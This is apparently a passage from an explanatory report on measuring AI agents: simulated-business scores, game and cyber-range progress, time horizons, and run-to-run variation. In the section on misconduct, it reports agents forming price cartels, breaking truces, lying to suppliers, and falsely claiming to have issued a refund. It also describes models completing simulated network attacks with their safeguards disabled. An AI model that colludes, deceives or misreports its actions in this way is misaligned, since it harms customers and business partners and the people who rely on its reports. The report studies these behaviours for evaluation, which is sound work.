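The best agent made 27.3% as much as the humans, and six of the 16 pairings of model and scaffold finished below the script. Here too, other measures would rank some agents above the humans. The humans earned more by selling far more goods at thinner margins, so a ranking by profit margin would put them below 14 of the 16 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the humans in both scaffolds on store rating, which reflects the quality of products and service. Ratings and margins help explain how a shop makes its money, but a shop can do well on both and remain very small.

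Three runs are too few to establish which agent is best. The *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, puts the spread of large and small scores on the same scale. It was 3.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct and 55.1% for the leader, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, whose standard deviation was about 33,000 yuan. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval for the leader's average would run from below zero to about 141,000 yuan. That range includes the averages of all the other agents.

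*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated startup for a year. An agent starts with $200,000, manages employees and chooses contracts, while the payroll grows and some clients act against its interests. The paper tests 12 models with three seeds each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, and GLM-5 with $1.21 million at an eleventh of the inference cost. Only three models consistently finished with more than the initial $200,000. Failure to detect the hostile clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, which is more useful for a developer to know than the average balance.

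The headline results include no human score, so they don't show how Claude Opus 4.6, which multiplied its capital more than sixfold, compares with people. In MerchantBench, the best agents grew 3,000 yuan almost twentyfold but were still far behind three human beginners.

### NetHack progress on a scale of human wins

Games also provide ready-made scores. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six game environments and scores runs in each from 0 to 100. In three of them, a run scores 100 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In Crafter, a survival game, the score is the percentage of milestones reached, such as collecting a new resource or making a tool.

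NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, was harder to score. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps. The game's own points are a poor measure of progress, since a player can collect them by killing monsters on the early levels without getting much closer to winning. Paglieri and colleagues replaced them with a scale in which each dungeon level, and each experience level (the game's measure of how far the character has developed), is worth the share of human games that went on to win after reaching it.

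A winning game has to get past the earlier levels, so the value of a level is approximately

value = number of games won / number of games that reached the level

Suppose that there are records of 1,000 human games, of which 10 ended in a win. The numbers are invented.

| Dungeon level | Games that reached it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 500 | 2% |
| 6 | 200 | 5% |
| 12 | 50 | 20% |
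| 25 | 20 | 50% |

This calibration has advantages over equal weights. The points have a meaning, the maximum score corresponds to winning the game, and nobody has to guess how much harder level 12 is than level 6. If most players die at a particular stage, getting past it earns many points.

The same arithmetic keeps scores for early progress close to zero, because the score starts very small and doubles only when half of the remaining players drop out. In the invented example, an agent that reaches level 6 has gone further than 80% of the human games but scores only 5%. The best model on NetHack in 2024, o1-preview, averaged 1.5%.

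Such differences disappear in an overall average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o averaged 32.6% and 32.3% over BALROG's games, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.5 points. If the six environments count equally, a model that tripled its NetHack score from 0.5% to 1.5% would raise its overall score by less than 0.2 points. An evaluator who cares about early progress could also report the level reached, or use the logarithm of the value, which rises by the same amount each time the number of surviving players halves.

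The calibration describes human players, who have usually built up a strong character by the time they reach level 12. An agent that rushes down the stairs with a weak character earns the same value for the dungeon level, though its chance of winning from there is much lower.

### One good run in five

A score measured in money has no endpoint comparable to winning a game. Backlund and Petersson suggest treating Vending-Bench as saturated once models understand its rules well enough to reach a high net worth with little variation between runs, but they don't say how high that net worth must be.

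The lack of a maximum also affects the average. One run in five can raise the mean by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by any amount on an open-ended scale. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $571.85 in the original Vending-Bench, above the initial $500, even though four of its five runs failed within days without selling anything. Each of those four must have ended between $476, the model's worst result, and $500. The five results add up to $2,859.25, so the remaining run finished between $859 and $955, above the human's result.

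Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs were similarly split, which its average does not show. Two of them ended no higher than $500, so the other three averaged over $3,370. o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five runs and Sonnet in three of five, so o3-mini was the better model by that measure.

Later models still have such splits. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) ran 18 models through a simulated year of online retail, five times each. Four models went bankrupt in some runs but not others, and two GPT-5.5 runs ended by day 17, before any revenue had settled. Plotting every run, as Backlund and Petersson did for their top two models, makes such splits easy to see. Andon Labs' leaderboard also offers a geometric mean, which gives less weight to unusually large balances.

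### Choosing a zero and a reference

One way to make an open-ended score easier to interpret is to compare it to a reference, usually a human result:

normalized score = (agent's score − zero point) / (reference score − zero point)

The zero point should be what an agent gets for doing nothing useful. In the original Vending-Bench, every agent received $500 at the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 263% of the human result if the zero point is $0, and 499% if it is $500, which counts only profit.

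In MerchantBench, the leading agent scores 27.3% when zero on the scale is set at zero yuan. When zero is set at the script's result instead, the agent scores 18% and six of the pairings have negative scores. Neither choice is wrong. The first score is the agent's total assets as a percentage of the human's, and the second is how far the agent got from the script's simple rule toward the human's result.

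A percentage of human performance also depends on the human reference used. The research group Epoch AI quotes an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year of Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about 25% of that. The human reference in the original Vending-Bench, however, was one newcomer who played for five hours, and MerchantBench uses the average of three beginners. Scores of 25% and 27% of human performance on two different benchmarks are therefore hardly comparable.

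Within a single benchmark, normalization doesn't change the order of the agents' average scores, because it only shifts and rescales them. The order can change when an evaluator averages several benchmarks, because a benchmark with a weak human reference produces large percentages that can dominate the average.

### When misconduct raises the score

A bank balance records how much an agent earned and nothing about how. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, and each is scored on its own balance. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 across those games and broke 11 truces, compared with two for its GPT rival and one for Kimi. (The average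 of $11,182 in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) is the same as Opus 5's average from playing alone, so it is probably not an Arena result.)

Some of the dishonesty clearly saved money. In a solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each. It told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had requested but not received, and the new supplier matched it. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes honest mistakes about prices, which are common.

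It is less clear how much misconduct adds to the scores overall. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and made less than Opus 5. But GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of them and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so a better test would run the same model many times with and without an instruction to deal honestly, and compare the balances.

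Misconduct also varies from run to run. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. An evaluator who watched only one of those runs would have had a one in four chance of seeing no cartel.

Designers can build penalties into the environment. MerchantBench fines shops for late shipments, returns and bad reviews, and a lower store rating reduces demand. But an agent that maximizes profit will treat a fine as one more cost. The human participants paid the most in fines, 5,622 yuan on average, and this barely reduced their earnings. That may be acceptable for late parcels, but most owners would want to know about fraud or price-fixing even if it was profitable.

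Reporting conduct separately avoids having to assign it a dollar value. *E-Commerce Bench* lists six capabilities alongside final assets, and its top earner, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranks 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud by others. An evaluator could also add a count of the agent's own lies and broken agreements. Vending-Bench 2's leaderboard has no such column. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $8,017.59, but *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model earned part of this by deceiving suppliers and falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund.

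## How partial progress relates to full success

Most tasks can be finished, whereas a simulated business can always earn a little more. When a task can be finished, an agent's progress score and its rate of full success can be far apart, as they were in Shi and colleagues' office tests, because finishing requires every step to go right.

### A chain of equal steps

Suppose a task has n steps that an agent must do in order, and the agent passes each step with the same probability q, whatever happened before. The first failure ends the run. To finish, the agent has to pass all n steps:

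probability of full success = q × q × … × q = qⁿ

To find the average number of steps completed, take the steps one at a time. The agent completes the first with probability q, the second with probability q² (it has to pass both), and so on up to qⁿ. The average is the sum of these probabilities:

expected steps = q + q² + … + qⁿ = q(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The last form is a shortcut. Multiplying the sum by q moves every term along by one place, so subtracting the result from the original sum leaves only q − qⁿ⁺¹, and dividing by 1 − q gives the formula. For a task with 32 steps:

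| Chance of passing each step | Expected steps | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |

Average progress more than doubles between the first two rows, but the success rate hardly changes. An evaluator who ran the better of these two agents ten times would see no successes about 71% of the time. Between the last two rows, average progress rises by half and the success rate almost triples. A progress score is therefore most useful for comparing agents that rarely finish, and the success rate becomes informative once agents finish more often.

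### A 32-step simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published results that can be compared with those in this table. It builds cyber ranges, which are practice computer networks for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI divides the complete attack into 32 steps.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. No model completed every step, even with 100 million tokens. The best single run completed 22 steps.

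The first success came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Both figures are for 100 million tokens, so the fair comparison for the 22 is Opus 4.6's average at the same limit, which was 16. A later version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

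The number of runs behind each average in the April comparison depends on the model and on the token budget:

| Models | Runs, up to 10M tokens | Runs, 10M to 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

Where the number of runs falls from 15 to 5 at 10 million tokens, the average can shift simply because it no longer includes the other ten runs.

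### Testing the chain against the results

The chain formula can also be used to calculate q, and then a success rate, from the average number of steps completed. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a q of about 0.953 and a success rate of 22%, but it finished none of its ten runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to a q of 0.976 and a success rate of 46%, and it finished three of ten. If these calculated rates were right, the two models together would finish three or fewer of their twenty runs only about 5% of the time.

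The failed runs also differ from the prediction. Ten runs with an average of 22 steps make 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the seven failures averaged about 18, while the chain predicts about 13. The chain also predicts that a third of Opus 4.6's runs get past 22 steps, but no run in AISI's paper did. None of these comparisons is decisive, because averages over ten runs are uncertain too, but they all suggest that agents pass the early steps more reliably than the later ones.

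That fits AISI's estimates of how long the steps take people. The best run in its paper completed 69% of the steps, but AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours for that part and 14 for the whole attack, so the run covered only 43% of the work. If the agent completed the first 22 steps, those take an expert 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten take 48 minutes each. (AISI's later post puts the whole attack at 20 hours.)

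When the steps have different probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the two formulas become:

full success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

expected steps = q₁ + q₁q₂ + … + q₁q₂…qₙ

The order of the steps does not affect the success rate, but it greatly affects the average. Suppose an agent is certain to pass 31 of the 32 steps and passes the remaining one 30% of the time. Its success rate is 30% wherever the hard step is, but its average is 9.6 steps if the hard step comes first, 22.2 if it comes nineteenth and 31.3 if it comes last.

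The middle case closely matches Mythos Preview's results, with 30% success, an average of 22 and failures at 18 steps. Several moderately hard steps could produce the same figures, so the match doesn't prove that the nineteenth step was the obstacle. An average of 22 out of 32 is compatible with any success rate from zero (every run stops at step 22) to 69% (every run either finishes or gets nowhere). An evaluator can narrow down the possibilities by reporting, for each step, how many runs reached it and how many passed it.

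When an agent gets stuck early in a task, its score also doesn't show whether it could have done the later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best of the seven models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed this range, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. As AISI points out, this failure doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

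The chain model also assumes that there is only one route. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models found routes through it. The designers of such a task cannot list in advance the steps that a successful run will take.

Agents sometimes skip steps because of a mistake in the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error in Zero Energy gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In the chain, a head start of ten of the 32 steps would raise the success rate from 19% to 32% if q were 0.95.

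### What 3, 6 and 12 successes establish

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. For 3 successes in 10, an exact 95% confidence interval (calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count) is 7% to 65%. For 6 in 10, it is 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview is better at this range. If two equally good versions had ten runs each and nine successes in total, their counts would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it improved.

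The Zero Energy results from December 2026 are much clearer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The interval for 12 out of 12 is 74% to 100%. AISI counts only GPT-6 Astra's completed runs, which is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the agent. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval from 72% to 62%.

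These intervals reflect only chance variation between runs under the same conditions. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and according to Thesis9, no security team was watching the simulated network. The results therefore don't show how the models would perform against a defended network.

### The token budget is part of the score

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. A reader who sees only one of these scores could badly misjudge the model. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of steps to the average, just under two for Opus 4.6. The averages showed no sign of leveling off at 100 million tokens.

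AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and the security company Irregular found the same pattern in shorter, separate tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The scaffolds compressed the record of earlier work so that agents could keep working past their models' context limits. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a small budget can also understate the difference between model generations.

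A run at the 50-million limit cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60, although the total is large across many tasks and repeats. Irregular suggests choosing a limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes.

In an invented example, ten runs with a $2 limit cost $20 in total and produce one success, at $20 per success. With a $10 limit, they cost $60 and produce six successes, at $10 each. With a $50 limit, a seventh run succeeds at a cost of $30, and the other three fail after using the full $50 each. The total is $200, or about $29 per success. The $10 limit gives the lowest cost per success, but an evaluator who wants to know the most the agent can do should choose $50.

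AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell whether a model did poorly because it was weak or because its budget was too small. It also notes that its findings may not apply to other kinds of work. Some results suggest that large budgets help less on software tasks.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

On Zero Energy, none of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs succeeded, but every completed run of GPT-6 Astra did. Researchers have argued about jumps like this since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks among the examples.

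Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. One of their main examples was GPT-3's arithmetic. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens exactly right with probability about p^L, as in the chain formula. As p rises steadily, the share of exactly correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, especially when the answers are long, while a score that gives credit for each correct token rises smoothly.

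*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes the argument. Suppose a model of size s has an underlying score z = a log s + b, and a test counts the model as successful only when z is above a threshold. The reported result then switches from 0 to 1 at one particular size, even though z rises gradually with size.

Other researchers have found jumps in continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at many points during training. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once the training loss (the model's error in predicting text) fell below a certain level.

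*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on sums of lengths they had not trained on. The models fell into two separate groups. Exact-match scoring could have caused this split, so the study rescored each model by its largest error on any single token, which is a continuous measure, and the two groups remained.

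Researchers also dispute what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not meet Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. Their argument shows that all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump without a sudden change in the model, but not that every jump is an artifact.

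An evaluator of agents can plot progress and success for the same runs to check whether the success rate makes improvement look more sudden. On The Last Ones, success went from 0 of 10 for Opus 4.6 to 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, while average progress went from 16 steps to 22. The success rate does make the change look more sudden, but the improvement was fast on either scale. The models were released about two months apart, and in the chain model the chance of failing a step halved between them, from 4.7% to 2.4%.

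### When only finishing counts

For many purposes, a smooth score measures the wrong thing. A WebShop customer who receives the wrong jacket has to send it back, however many of the requirements it meets. A nearly finished job can even take more work than one the agent never started, if someone has to find and repair the mistakes. A pass mark also makes a test harder to misread. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

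Partial progress is also a poor guide to future success if the agent cannot complete one of the steps. An agent that always passes the first 31 of 32 steps but can never pass the last has a progress score of 97%, yet it will never complete the task, however many times it is run.

But an unfinished run can still matter. A company already has a serious problem if an attacker has partly taken over its network, and a person could finish what the agent started. The best run in AISI's tests before Mythos Preview completed work that would take an expert about six hours, which a success rate of zero doesn't reflect. Whether to give partial credit depends on what the unfinished work is worth, and the evaluator has to decide that for each kind of task.

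### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gets a continuous measure from pass-or-fail results without using subgoals. It gives an agent tasks of many different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs rather than how long the agent takes, and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon.

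METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

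log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and the logarithm on the left is natural. The fit gives each agent an α, which reflects its ability, and a β, which measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is where log₂ t = α/β. For an 80% horizon, the left side is log 4, or 1.39.

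A hypothetical agent with an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, because (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 is about 4.7 and 2^4.7 is about 26. If tasks were instead chains of equal steps, with the same chance of failure in every minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 41 minutes.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

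### Current horizons and their uncertainty

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the update's main findings as that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

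Long horizons are hard to measure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks, that it had often estimated their human times instead of measuring them, and that the best models were already solving nearly all the tasks. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its task collection at the time. The November update added longer tasks.

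Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models fail only a few of the tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

The human times are another weak point. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours.

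Equal ratios of time may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AISI calculates separate time horizons for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, it estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, so these results set no upper limit on its horizon. AISI says that without the token limit, the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon.

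## Why identical runs end differently

Claude Mythos Preview completed its attack on the same simulated network in three of ten attempts. Such differences can come from the sampler that picks the model's tokens, small numerical differences on the servers, random events in the environment, a simulated user, a language model that judges the result, or a hosting service that changes or fails. An evaluator can measure the effect of one source by repeating that part of the test and holding the rest fixed, though this is easier for some sources than for others.

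### Token sampling

A setting called the *temperature* controls how often the sampler draws unlikely tokens. At temperature T, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1 the sampler picks them with those probabilities, and at temperature 0.5 it picks them with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token.

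Two runs that sample tokens separately soon diverge. If they had a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, they would have only a 37% chance of being identical after 100 tokens (0.99¹⁰⁰). Once they differ, every later token depends on slightly different text.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference in behavior had to come from the model. Setting the temperature to 0 as well should remove the variation caused by sampling, but *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that some reasoning models don't accept that setting.

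### Numerical differences at temperature 0

Runs can differ even at temperature 0 because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Rounding makes identical runs differ only if the order of the additions changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. An agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

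The lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). An evaluator who hosts the model can use such routines to remove this source of variation, but the model runs somewhat slower because the routines cannot adapt to the batch size.

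Such tiny differences matter only when no token is clearly the most likely, which happens many times in a long run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of hardware and found that those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, tests agents with and without a simulated user who steps in only after the first attempt has failed. The first attempts in the two set-ups are therefore exact repeats, although the benchmark wasn't designed to compare them. Even at temperature 0, the result switched between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with one model and 104 of 820 with another. Rounding may not explain all of these switches, because the comparison doesn't rule out variation in the software the agents were running.

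### Sixty thousand runs on software tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on a much larger scale. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and the one each model's developers recommend). They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

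The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one pass through the benchmark, as the mean and standard deviation of ten passes.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
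| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for instance, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could easily see a gain of two or three points by chance.

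Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings and no lower in the other two. The increases may be chance, because with only ten passes the true standard deviation could be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. But the results do show that temperature 0 does not eliminate the variation. It can also change what the evaluator is measuring. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

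These results all come from software sandboxes, with no simulated users or language-model judges. Both scaffolds kept the complete history of each run. Agents in commercial use often summarize their earlier work to save space, and two summaries of the same history may leave out different things. Bjarnason and colleagues leave that source of variation to future work.

### Two runs that part at token 94

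The researchers also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differ. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Runs always diverged within the first 1% of their length.

In one of their examples, the agent had to add a method to Paginator, the part of the website-building toolkit Django that divides long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

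The first run then guessed the file's location and searched only that file. The second searched the whole directory and read more of the surrounding code. Both found the right file. The first run failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second found the correct place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the small difference in wording cascaded into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it. Nearly all runs diverge early, including those that end the same way. Devstral-2 in nano-agent, for example, solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts. The agent in the first Django run could also have recovered, since it had the right file open when it made its mistake.

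A direct test would save the state just after token 94 on each side, restart from it many times, and compare the success rates. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) already uses this method for a different question, replaying saved snapshots of agents that have run into trouble so that only the recovery action and the model's sampling vary.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) applied the same idea to the end of a run. In simulated medical consultations, it kept the agent's whole history and repeatedly generated only the final diagnosis. For 17 to 34% of the runs, depending on the model, the same history led to both correct and incorrect diagnoses, so the outcome wasn't settled until the last step. The share for all cases is probably lower, because the tested runs came from cases that the agent had sometimes solved and sometimes not.

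### Random environments and simulated users

Some environments are random by design, such as Vending-Bench, which adds noise to daily sales. Others vary because they connect to something outside the evaluator's control. In *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), agents search the live web for the research tasks, so the same query may return different pages on different days. The other tasks use only local files, which removes that source of variation.

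An evaluator can fix an environment's seed to give every run the same random events, but this works only if the events don't depend on the agent. Suppose a simulated shop takes all its random numbers from one list. An agent that makes one extra sale uses up one extra number, so every later event gets a different number. The designer can prevent this by assigning each day and each customer a number in advance. The evaluator can measure how much variation the environment causes on its own by replaying one recorded series of actions under many seeds.

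A simulated user is harder to hold fixed, because its replies depend on what the agent writes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 tasks in which GPT-5.4 plays a user who sends pictures and sometimes changes their mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged both the agent and the user. Two Qwen models swapped places when the team dropped every task on which the user had failed, although the paper reports that the ranking of the agents did not change. The two models were less than half a point apart both times.

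However, the filter is a weak safeguard. In a sample of 100 runs, a person found ten in which the user had behaved implausibly. The judge caught four of these and wrongly flagged another 17. A better way to isolate the user's effect would be to save a conversation just before the user speaks, generate the user's reply many times, and see how often the final result changes.

### Separating the judge from the agent

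Judges are another source of variation. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering, notes that their verdicts can vary between repeated calls even at temperature 0. This source is the easiest to isolate, because an evaluator can store the runs and have the judge assess them again.

Ma and colleagues did this three times for two agents. They also repeated the whole test three times, with a new user, run and verdict each time. The table shows the standard deviation of the success rate in percentage points.

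| Agent | Whole test repeated | Same runs judged again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The two columns are comparable only if they describe the same agents and tasks. The runs in the first column used GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, but the second column doesn't give a reasoning level. It was probably also high, because the first judging works out to about 41.5% from the scores, which matches the published result for high reasoning (medium reasoning scored 36.1%). The tasks may have differed slightly, because one of the judging scores for Kimi is 40.38%, which is 107 out of 265 and can't be a whole number of tasks out of 258.

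Repeating the whole test includes judging it afresh, so the first column contains both kinds of noise. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

variance of the whole test = variance from the runs + variance from the judge

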